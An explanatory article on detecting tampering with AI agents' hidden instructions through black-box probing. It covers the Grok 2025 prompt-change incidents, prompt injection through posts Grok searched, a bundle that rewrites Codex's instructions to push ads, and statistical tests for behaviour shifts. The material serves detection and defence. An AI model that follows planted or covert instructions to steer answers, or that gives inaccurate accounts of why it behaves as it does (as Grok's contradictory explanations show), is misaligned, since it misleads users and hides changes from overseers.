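# Detecting tampering with an AI agent's hidden instructions by probing its behaviour

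## Hidden instructions and how they can be altered

An AI agent is a program in which a language model answers requests and can also act, for example by searching the web, editing files or opening a support ticket. Before the model receives anything a user types, it has usually received a lot of text from the company that runs the agent, the company that made the model and the developers of the agent's tools. This text sets the agent's name and tone, and can also determine which subjects it avoids, which products it recommends and which sources it ignores. Hidden instructions are the text or rules that a model receives in this way and users do not see.

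Anyone who can edit an agent's hidden instructions can change its behaviour for all its users at once, without touching the model. Adding a sentence takes a minute and needs none of the data or computing power that retraining would. Users have only black-box access, meaning that they can send requests and read responses but cannot inspect the model, its instructions or its software. A request sent to learn something about the agent is called a probe, and probing is the only test open to most outsiders who suspect a change.

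### What the model reads

A language model continues a single sequence of text, so anything meant to influence its answer has to be in that sequence. For example, a customer might type to a bank's support agent, "There's a charge on my card I don't recognise. What can I do?"

The bank, as the operator, has written a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. This prompt might give the agent a name, limit it to the bank's products and send fraud cases to a phone line. If the bank rents its model, the company that hosts the model may put its own text ahead of the bank's. According to the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI, which makes the Grok models, adds a fixed prefix about its safety policy to requests that come through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model.

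The bank's agent also has tools for looking up transactions, opening disputes and searching the help pages. Each tool has a short description that the model relies on to decide when to use it. A description such as "Use only if the customer has already contacted the merchant" therefore works as an instruction, even though it looks like documentation.

A small program called a chat template then turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. It marks where the system prompt ends and the customer's turn begins, and it can add text of its own, such as the default system prompt that some templates supply when the operator has written none. Many templates are written in Jinja, a language for documents with blanks to fill in and passages that appear only under certain conditions. Companies write system prompts in Jinja too. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces a Grok prompt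 from xAI's files in which one line appears only when web search is on and others appear only when the memory feature is on. Two people can therefore send Grok the same words and get answers under different instructions without any tampering.

The model's first output is a call to the search tool. The agent's software runs the search and adds the bank's help page on card charges to the sequence, and the model continues from there. Because the help page is now in the same stream of text as the system prompt, a sentence in it can act as an instruction, and strangers can exploit this. In February 2025, Grok 3 searched posts on the social network X while composing its answers. Fabian Stelzer, an X user, posted an instruction there together with a made-up word, and Grok then answered requests containing that word with a haiku praising a particular product. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher,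 recorded the episode on his weblog. The made-up word was a trigger, the condition in a request that activates a hidden instruction.

A separate filter may block the answer before it reaches the customer. The result the customer sees reflects the governing policy, which is the set of rules the agent actually follows, whether they come from the model's training, hidden instructions or a filter.

Suppose someone wants fewer customers to dispute charges. They could add the sentence "Do not bring up disputes unless the customer does" anywhere in the agent's hidden instructions, and customers would get much the same evasive answer.

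| Layer | Who normally writes it | Who else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's prefix | The company that hosts the model | An insider there; a reseller in between |
| System prompt | The operator | An insider; whoever supplied a ready-made prompt |
| Chat template | The model's developer | Whoever repackages the model file |
| Tool descriptions | The authors of the tools | Anyone who can update the tool |
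| Retrieved documents | The operator, or the public | Anyone who can publish where the agent searches |

A deployment is the running combination of model, system prompt, chat template, tools, documents and software. Larger agents have more layers of instructions. For example, Willison found in the source code of Grok Build, a coding agent that xAI open-sourced in 2026, that the main agent's system prompt is in one file and the prompt for its subagents is in another.

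### Customisation and tampering

Most hidden instructions are ordinary customisation. An operator may tell its agent to discuss only banking, for example, and may change that instruction every week. Tampering is a change to a deployment's instructions that its responsible operator did not authorise, or that differs from what was declared. Neither the instructions nor the agent's responses reveal who approved a change or what was declared.

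In a borderline case from October 2026, Redact, a privacy company, found notes for an AI in WhatsApp's help pages that did not appear on the reader's screen. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, describes how his team searched all 545 pages that the help centre links to. The search found nearly 100 such notes, according to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), which relays a report by the magazine WIRED. One note instructed the assistant not to recommend any data protection authority to a user who complained about deleting an account, although WhatsApp's European privacy policy states that users may complain to a regulator. WhatsApp replied that the notes were for its own support chatbot, that a bug had exposed them, and that it wanted the chatbot to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice.

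By the company's account, this was not tampering, because the operator meant the chatbot to have these instructions. WhatsApp's privacy policy describes users' rights but makes no promise about what a chatbot will bring up, so it is hard to argue that the instructions contradicted it. Careful probing would have shown that the chatbot avoided mentioning regulators, but not whether the company or a rogue employee had written the rule.

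Insiders are the most obvious suspects in an unauthorised change because they already have access to the prompt. In its current risk framework, xAI (2026) counts system prompts among its safeguards and insider threats among the dangers its security measures should address.

A reseller can also alter the instructions. An LLM gateway, for example, passes its customers' requests on to other companies' models and can change the text in both directions. The altered text can still look plausible to both the customer and the model's maker. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) refers to academic work that caught some gateways intercepting user data and adding tool calls the model had not chosen to make.

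Drimel's team at the security company Check Point examined Haiou, a bundle that people install to remove the restrictions from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Haiou also rewrites the global instructions that Codex reads in every session, so that a plain greeting brings up an advertisement for a gateway. People who installed it wanted to change their agent's instructions, but not in this way. Check Point did not see Haiou steal anything and found no sign that the gateway was malicious. It also tried the injected instruction on Claude Code, another agent, which declined to follow it, so the effect of altered instructions depends on the model. Someone who repackages a freely available model can likewise edit the chat template inside, even so that the model misbehaves only on rare requests, and few people who download the file will read the template.

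### Who can see what

An ordinary user sees little besides their own conversation. Some products also show the agent's searches, which can be revealing. In July 2025 Willison watched Grok 4 search X for Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Palestine.

An outside auditor usually has black-box access too, but can use it more systematically by sending hundreds of requests, repeating each one, changing a single word at a time and storing every response. Many auditors work through the API because it is easy to automate, but the model may have different hidden instructions there than in the app. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, but these do not apply to its API, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes. An auditor who tests a model through the API and finds nothing odd has therefore learned little about the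 app.

The operator can read its own prompt, search its logs, and delete lines of the prompt one at a time to see which one produces a behaviour. It can also compare the files it is running with the ones it approved, usually by cryptographic hash. But it cannot see inside layers run by other companies. A bank that buys model access through a gateway, for example, has only black-box access to that gateway.

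Publishing the instructions gives outsiders a declared text to compare with the agent's behaviour. A Future of Life Institute survey from November 2025 found that Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were not transparent about theirs. Anthropic's published versions left out the descriptions of the model's tools. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to provide the system prompt in a report on each model.

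### The Grok incidents of 2025

xAI began to publish its prompts after two changes that it said it had not authorised. They are still the best-documented cases of tampering at a large provider.

The February change was a single line. A user of X asked Grok to print the instructions it followed when answering who spreads the most disinformation on X. eWeek reported that the reply listed rules the user had not written, including one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line was part of Grok's search instructions, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that it was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone and the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer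 blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

The confirmation matters a lot here because a model that prints its instructions may be copying them or making them up, and the printout looks the same either way. Grok's ordinary answers would also have been poor evidence, since an answer that omits some sources looks like any other answer.

The May change was obvious because on Wednesday 14 May, Grok's account on X began to answer unrelated posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that the South African government strongly denies. Associated Press' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) lists posts about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service among those that triggered the remarks. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by giving it a photograph from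 a dog show and asking "is this true?" Grok replied with a paragraph on the genocide claim.

Golbeck observed that the answer did not depend on the question and that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although chatbot output normally varies. She inferred that someone had hard-coded the response and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. Late on Thursday xAI confirmed the main part of this. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company said that an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". If Golbeck was right about the mistake, it exposed the change. Had the instruction applied only to questions about South Africa, it would have reached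 far fewer people, and they would have seen a slanted answer to a contentious question, which is much easier to attribute to the model's training.

Grok gave contradictory explanations. In one reply, quoted in *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025), it described itself as "instructed to accept white genocide as real". When Mediaite asked about the episode on Thursday, Grok instead attributed it to a fine-tuning update, meaning extra training that alters the model itself (*Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'*, 2025). xAI's statement contradicts this second explanation. Only xAI's account supports the claim that the change was unauthorised, because outsiders could establish that the replies had changed but not who had approved the change.

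xAI told the Associated Press's readers and everyone else on X what it would do next. 

xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Because the change had bypassed code review, it would also add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without one. The repository is still on xAI's GitHub page and covers both the chat assistant and the bot on X.

On 8 July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI itself had changed Grok's instructions, which now told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The same week, Grok produced antisemitic replies and xAI removed a directive from the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Willison read the published prompt and guessed that the line about media bias and another encouraging politically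 incorrect claims were responsible.

xAI then ran the test that only an operator can run, removing lines and watching what happened, and blamed different ones. Among them was a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that text anywhere in the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. The instructions in force differed from the declared ones, so this meets the second half of the definition of tampering, even though the company wrote them and a clumsy publishing routine may be the whole explanation. Willison also passed on an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt was enough to explain the replies, since small prompt changes do not push other companies' models into racism.

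### What a prober can ask

The most modest question a prober can ask is whether something has changed. Answering it requires a baseline of responses from a time when the deployment was believed to be sound. Nobody needed a baseline in May 2025, because remarks about South Africa under a dog photograph are strange by any standard, but detecting the February line would have required one.

A prober can test whether a hidden prompt is one they already know by checking which candidate text, such as a published prompt or last month's version, fits the agent's responses. In early July 2025, the published prompt for Grok's bot on X was not the one the bot was using.

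The X user in February got the actual wording of the instructions by asking for it. An agent may instead refuse or invent a convincing text, and the prober then has to infer the probable wording from the agent's behaviour.

An altered prompt is only one possible cause of a change in an agent's behaviour. The provider may have swapped or retrained the model, a filter may have changed, or the agent may have retrieved a new document. By xAI's account, no hidden instruction caused Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts, although they looked very much like the result of one. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none of its own and searched for its maker's. xAI addressed the behaviour by adding a line to the system prompt.

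## Comparing responses with an earlier baseline

An outsider who suspects that someone has changed an agent's instructions can save its answers to a fixed list of questions, ask the same questions a month later and compare. The two sets will differ somewhat even if the instructions haven't changed, because a language model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but even at temperature zero a model behind an API may give different answers to the same request. According to *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), Atıl and colleagues found in 2025 that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs of the same queries. So the prober needs to know whether the two sets differ by more than chance would produce.

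Reading the answers side by side is a poor way to detect tampering. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) shows what one model wrote about abortion policy under two system prompts. Under "You are a helpful assistant", it listed points of agreement and dispute. When the prompt instead cast it as a respected member of a conservative Christian community who never mentions their faith, it recommended protecting unborn children, supporting mothers and making abortion rare. This is steering, in which a model does not refuse to answer but slants the content towards a prescribed view. A user who saw only the second answer would have little reason to suspect a hidden instruction.

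### A permutation test on embeddings

Kröger and Barkett take their test from Prompt Detective, a method that Levin and colleagues published in 2025 for finding out whether a company is using someone else's system prompt. The original compares a suspect service with a reference model running the known prompt. For monitoring, the same service at an earlier date takes the place of the reference. The steps are:

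1. Write *n* questions on the subject of interest, ask each one *k* times and store the answers as the baseline.
2. Later, ask each question *k* times again.
3. Turn every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts have similar numbers.
4. Average all the baseline embeddings into one vector *a* and all the later ones into another vector *b*. Compute their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge.
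5. For each question, pool its 2*k* embeddings, shuffle them and deal them back into two groups of *k*. Recompute the two averages and their cosine similarity. Repeat this many times.
6. Count how often a reshuffled similarity is as low as the observed one, or lower. That share is the p-value. If it is below a threshold, here 0.05, report a change.

Steps 5 and 6 are a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the date on an answer is an arbitrary label, so the similarity under the true dates should be typical of the similarities under shuffled dates. The test shuffles dates only among answers to the same question, because answers to different questions differ a lot even when nothing has changed. If it shuffled dates across questions, one group could end up with most of the answers about, say, school prayer. Low similarities would then be common by chance and would hide a real change.

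A small example illustrates what the p-value can and cannot do. A prober asks a bank's support agent two questions about card charges, each three times before a suspected change and three times after it. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but in this example each has two, which add up to 1. The first is the share of the answer that deals with disputing the charge.

| | Earlier answers | Later answers |
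|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Question 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

The average vectors are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and their cosine similarity is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. Each question has six answers, and there are 20 ways to choose which three to label "earlier", so the two questions together have 20 × 20 = 400 relabellings, few enough to check them all. The true labelling gives 0.47, and so does swapping every label, because the two average vectors trade places. The other 398 give higher values, the lowest being 0.64. The p-value is therefore 2/400, or 0.005, which is the smallest this design can produce, however much the agent has changed.

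With only one question, there would be 20 relabellings and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.1, so a test at the 0.05 level could never detect a change. With five questions there are 3.2 million relabellings, and the test samples them at random. Kröger and Barkett's algorithm can return a p-value of exactly zero if no sampled relabelling gives a result as extreme as the real data. The usual fix is to add one to both the number of sampled relabellings at least as extreme as the real data and the total number sampled.

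The statistic can also miss real changes. If the later answers to question 1 moved away from disputes and the answers to question 2 moved towards them by the same amount, both average vectors would be (0.5, 0.5), the similarity would be 1 and the test would find nothing. Changes in real embeddings are unlikely to cancel exactly, but they may well cancel partially. The average is also insensitive to spread, so a loss of variety around an unchanged average would barely affect the statistic. Grok's replies in May 2025 were odd partly because they were so alike.

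### How well it worked in trials

Kröger and Barkett tested the method by altering system prompts themselves. They had GPT-4o write five questions for each experiment. One question in the religious experiment was how the model feels when a public figure thanks God or quotes scripture. Each trial compared two batches of answers from the same model. In most trials the second batch came from an altered prompt, and in the control trials the prompt stayed the same.

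Each religious alteration added a sentence to one of five bland prompts, giving the model one of 20 worldviews, from Catholic to Satanist. The conspiracy alterations told the model to sympathise with a theory, such as Pizzagate or the faked Moon landing, and to let this influence its answers without saying so. The questions were about general politics, such as the government's role in reducing inequality, and never touched on the theories.

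| Alteration | Model | Altered prompts caught | False alarms in controls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.98 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 1.00 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.99 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.98 |
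| Grok 4's real prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 1.00 |

In total, the test detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 controls. A threshold of 0.05 would allow about 10 false alarms.

The Grok 4 result is the weakest evidence in the table, despite the perfect score. The experiment was more realistic than the others because it used the long prompt that xAI publishes, but it tested only one altered version, written by hand, so the 37 detections are repetitions of a single comparison. The alteration was also large. It added a guideline favouring "traditional values" and rewrote four others to match, and the five questions asked about matters such as prayer in schools. The February 2025 line about Musk and Trump probably would not have changed the answers to any of them. A prober needs questions on the subject the tampering affects, and pairing sensitive questions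 with harmless ones, which a later section covers, helps to show whether a shift is confined to that subject.

The trials were also easy because the second batch came straight after the first, so only the prompt could have changed. A prompt alteration from a real incident would have been useful to test, but Kröger and Barkett could not use the one behind the "white genocide" replies because xAI never published it.

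### Alarms without tampering

Operators often edit their prompts, and the test also detects trivial edits. Kröger and Barkett report that in Levin and colleagues' work, even typos in a system prompt produced detectable shifts.

Models are just as sensitive to the wording of a question. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R.A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that differ in little more than the dots in his initials. The model said yes about 87% of the time to one and 95% to the other. They collected 168,700 answers to each, but a standard power calculation suggests that about 210 to each would detect a gap of this size four times out of five. With enough answers, almost any edit gives a p-value near zero, so a prober should also look at how far the answers moved. The procedure in *Statistical Hypothesis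 Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) computes both.

Acharyya and colleagues propose a test that allows for harmless variation. They collect several rewordings that the user considers equivalent, estimate the rate of "yes" for each, and raise an alarm only if the rate under test differs from the nearest of these rates by more than a set margin. An operator could apply this by running its agent under a dozen trivially edited prompts. An outsider cannot edit the prompt, but answers saved over several weeks might serve the same purpose, since they would reflect some ordinary edits. However, with a fixed number of answers per wording, each extra wording makes a real change easier to miss, because one noisy estimate may land near the rate under test. The theory so far covers only yes-or-no answers.

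Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let the prober choose a tolerance, which is how far answers may move without setting off an alarm. A separate program first scores each answer between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. To set a strict tolerance, they measured how far Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when only the sampling settings changed. With that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions of the model that had received further training on unrelated tasks. Detection fell as they raised the tolerance, as it should. To choose a tolerance, the prober must judge which changes matter and know beforehand which behaviour to score.

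Providers also update the underlying models. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 and tracked the embeddings of the answers. They saw gradual drift and sudden jumps. Some changes matched announced updates, and others had no known explanation. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Nogueira and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude drifted slightly to the right over 36 weeks of political questions, often when a new release came out. A later section covers how to tell a new model from new instructions.

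Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should stay the same from questions whose answers could change with the news. The first kind is much better for detecting tampering. If an agent can search the web, its answer to a question about a pending court case will eventually change and raise a false alarm.

### A baseline that is already altered

All of this assumes that nobody had tampered with the agent before the prober saved the first answers. If someone had already added the offending line, the earlier and later answers both reflect it, and the p-value will be unremarkable for as long as the line stays. For example, a prober who began collecting Grok's answers the day after the February edit would have found no sign of tampering the next day. The test might have raised an alarm only when xAI removed the line.

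The test is symmetric, so an alarm does not show which of the two periods involved tampering. Saving baselines on several dates helps, because a change then appears as a boundary between groups of dates. Recording the operator's announced changes also helps. Neither measure helps if the agent's instructions were altered before the first baseline was saved. In that case, a prober needs something other than the agent's past behaviour to compare with, such as a published prompt.

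### Repeated tests

Kröger and Barkett simulated a single check and point out that real monitoring would need many. A prober who tests 20 topics every week runs 1,040 tests a year. At a threshold of 0.05, an unchanged agent will produce about 52 false alarms, or one a week on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week would be about 64%. They are not independent, because each week's answers are compared with the same stored baseline. A baseline that is unrepresentative by chance can produce a run of false alarms on one topic, which looks a lot like a lasting change.

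The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the year's 1,040 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/1,040, or about 0.000048, which keeps the chance of any false alarm that year at 5% or less. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use the correction in *You've Changed* to compare texts on many features at once, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They conclude that a model has changed if the p-value for any one feature falls below the stricter threshold, so a prober can also see which feature changed.

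The toy case above could never pass this threshold, since its smallest possible p-value is 0.005. Four questions with three answers each could, because they have 160,000 relabellings. The test would also need more than 20,000 reshuffles, but these take almost no computing time. The main drawback is the loss of sensitivity. If a test at 0.05 would catch a given shift 80% of the time, the corrected test would catch it only about 10% of the time, assuming the statistic roughly follows a bell curve. Restoring the 80% takes about three times as many answers on every topic, every week.

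A compromise that requires less testing is to repeat any test that raises an alarm, using new answers from both the baseline and the current agent. The probability of two false alarms in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, so 1,040 tests a year would produce two or three such pairs. The prober has to save a second set of baseline answers in advance, because they can't be collected from the earlier agent later. The second test may also miss a real but small change.

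Both remedies treat each week's check as a new test. Richter and colleagues instead use a test whose result the prober can check as often as they like. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, on each new pair of answers, that the baseline and the current model will score differently. If the two differ by no more than the tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the gambler's wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, which is the threshold for an alarm. For 20 topics the prober would raise the threshold to 400 units, but weekly checks need no further correction. In their trials on models whose safety training they had deliberately removed, a few hundred prompts were often enough, and the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time.

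A gambler who has been losing slowly for months while nothing was wrong may take a long time to recover once something is. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, get around this by starting a new bet with one unit at every response and adding up all the winnings. The total after response *t* is

*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜ*r*ₜ),

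where λₜ is the size of the bet. The return *r*ₜ is the score of the new response minus the average score of a stored set of baseline responses. The scoring rule can change as responses come in, as long as it depends only on earlier ones, so a prober does not need to know in advance what the change will look like. One version has a language model suggest, in words, what may have changed.

This method limits how often false alarms happen, not the chance of ever having one. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 10,000, an unchanged agent will set it off at most once in 10,000 responses on average. A prober sending 20 questions a day would therefore wait at least 500 days on average for a false alarm. Suppose the total is 100 when someone alters the prompt, and each later response raises it by 10%. The alarm then goes off on the 49th response, in the third day. Strictly, the guarantee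 holds only as the stored set grows large, but Zhou and colleagues found that 30 responses gave effective control. They tested the method on streams of text and images, including notes from an AI scribe in a clinic, but not on altered prompts.

### Border inputs

The tests described so far need many complete answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of a handful of replies. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the temperature τ determines how strongly the choice favours the highest score. Token *i* with score *zᵢ* has a probability proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/τ). At very low temperature, most requests produce the same first token every time, and a small change to the model makes no visible difference. A border input is a request for which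 two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time, and a change then raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, a difference that would take a very large number of samples to detect. At temperature 0.01 its share rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the strength of the signal goes to zero when one token leads and, for almost any direction of change, to infinity when two or more are tied.

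Exact ties should almost never happen between real numbers, but they are fairly common in practice because computers round numbers and hardware adds noise. To find them, Chauvin and colleagues send very short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer, called border inputs. They then sample each border input 50 times as a baseline. Each later check samples five border inputs three times each, for a total of 15 tiny requests.

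Here, too, the simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever a token from the baseline fails to appear in the new samples, would cause many false alarms. With two tied tokens, three samples will all be the same a quarter of the time, so with five border inputs at least one would trigger a false alarm in about 76% of checks. In their experiments they therefore averaged the size of the difference over the five inputs. On live services they also counted a change only if the average stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least as long.

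In the laboratory, they tested only changes to the model itself. They altered nine small open models by further training, by deleting some of their internal numbers or by adding random noise to those numbers. They measured accuracy as the chance that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing. The method reached 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices. The best comparable method reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 to reach 0.88. The method still reached 0.87 when the alteration was a single step of further training.

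They found at least one border input for 78% of 131 services on the open market. They also monitored 53 services from an earlier sample for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year per service. One of the changes is confirmed in Together AI's changelog: the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

None of these experiments edited a system prompt, although Chauvin and colleagues list system prompt changes among the things their method is meant to detect and cite the Grok incidents as a motive. They also excluded services that counted more than 10 input tokens for a one-letter request, and a high count is expected when the provider puts a lot of its own text before the user's. The count is worth recording because if it rises from 9 tokens one week to 60 the next for the same request, someone has probably added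 text.

Border inputs would probably react to an edited prompt. The model reads any added sentence on every request, so the sentence could tip a tie even on a meaningless request unrelated to its subject. A prober would then not need to guess the subject, and that guess is the main difficulty with the embedding test. But the same sensitivity would make the method flag every typo in the prompt, and perhaps flag a change every day if the prompt contains the date. The method also requires setting the temperature and seeing the first token. Consumer apps usually allow neither, and some services hide the model's reasoning, which contains the first token. The method would also miss an altered chat template that inserts its extra sentence only when a request contains some trigger, because the text the model reads for every border input would stay the same.

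## Pairing sensitive requests with benign ones

A test against a baseline can show that an agent's answers have changed without showing which subject the change concerns. Suppose the bank's support agent has begun to turn down requests about disputed charges. Someone may have added a rule about disputes, but the model may also have become more cautious about everything, or the operator may have told it to stop drafting documents. A matched pair helps to tell these apart. It consists of two requests alike in form and difficulty, of which only one touches the sensitive subject. For the bank, a prober might send these two:

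- "Write a short, firm letter asking the bank to reverse a $60 charge for shoes that never arrived."
- "Write a short, firm letter asking the bank to raise my overdraft limit by $60."

If the agent refuses both requests, the reason could be the task of writing a letter or the firm tone. If it writes the second letter but keeps refusing the first, the subject is the most likely reason.

### Why one refusal proves little

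The same model, under the same instructions, can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, under different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a mix of refusals, partial answers and full answers, or of any two of these. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. At those rates, someone who sent the request once before a suspected change and once after would get a full or partial answer followed by a refusal a quarter of the time, even if the agent had not changed.

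Most of the instability was in borderline subjects. Nearly 90% of the copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's measure, but none of the self-harm requests were. This complicates probing, because the subjects someone might want to suppress, such as a regulator or a politician's record, are more like copyright than self-harm. The benign half of each pair will nearly always get an answer, so most of the random variation will be in the sensitive half, where it can be mistaken for a deliberate policy.

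Sending each request several times reduces the effect of random variation in the answers. For one of the models, a single answer matched the overall verdict from 20 samples only 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one sample at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at high ones and ten when the samples come from a mixture of temperatures. Consumer apps rarely disclose the temperature, so ten is the safer choice. Sending both requests in each of 40 pairs ten times takes 800 requests on each date.

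### Writing and checking the pairs

The most thorough recent example of the design is about Chinese politics. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) wrote 32 prompts on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive and paired each with a similarly structured prompt about another country. Questions about the killings at Tiananmen Square are paired with questions about Kent State, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. Xinjiang is paired with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara. Each of the eight topics appears in four tones, from a neutral question to a provocation, and both prompts in a pair have the same tone.

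Some Chinese models refused even the neutral question of what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refused only the accusatory and provocative versions. If Frank had used only provocative prompts, the results would have looked much the same, even though those Chinese models were reacting to the subject and Phi-4 to the tone.

GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive prompts in English with accurate detail, but refused about 19% of a smaller set in Chinese. The effect of a hidden instruction could also depend on language, so a prober should test the agent in the languages its customers use.

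Before sending the pairs to the suspect agent, the prober should try them on a control model that there is no reason to suspect, because a sensitive request may also be harmful in a way that any model would refuse. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused around 83% of a public set of 1,156 prompts meant to trigger Chinese censorship. Many of the prompts were simply unsafe requests with a Chinese setting. They therefore discarded any prompt of their own that one of three control models flagged as unsafe. Frank's control, Gemini 3.1 Flash, answered all 64 of his prompts neutrally, but he still left three pairs out of the comparisons because they did not cleanly isolate the subject.

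A request chosen as benign may also trigger a refusal. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect this was because a nearby rock inscription praises Mao Zedong. A prober who used that question as a harmless comparison would have underestimated the gap between the model's responses to sensitive and benign requests.

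Matched groups can also differ in something that wasn't matched. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, compared how six models discuss two groups of 200 books, matched by era and genre. Americans have formally asked schools or libraries to restrict the books in the first group, while those in the second have no such record. But the researchers estimate that about 65% of the restricted books contain sexual content, against about 5% of the others. A model that warns parents about sexual content wherever it occurs will warn more often about the restricted group, even if it has no information about the challenges. The comparison shows that models treat the two groups differently, but it can't isolate the effect of the restriction.

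### Measuring the change in the gap

With the pairs written and checked, the procedure is:

1. Send each request to the agent about ten times, in fresh conversations and in random order. Store every response, including errors.
2. Later, send all the requests again in the same way.
3. Score every response for refusal, and separately for steering.
4. For each date, subtract the benign refusal rate from the sensitive refusal rate. This is the gap.
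5. Subtract the baseline gap from the current gap.

If *s* and *b* are the refusal rates for the sensitive and benign requests, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the baseline and the later date, the estimate is

*D* = (*s*₁ − *b*₁) − (*s*₀ − *b*₀).

The first subtraction removes whatever affects both halves of a pair, such as the model becoming more cautious in general. The second removes whatever was already present at baseline, including a taboo from the model's training. The remaining change is specific to the subject if the sensitive and benign rates would otherwise have moved by the same amount.

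Suppose the prober sends the bank's agent 40 pairs and counts a request as refused if most of its ten samples were refusals.

| | Baseline | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests refused | 4 of 40 (10%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | +25 points |
| Benign requests refused | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | +2.5 points |
| Gap | 7.5 points | 30 points | +22.5 points |

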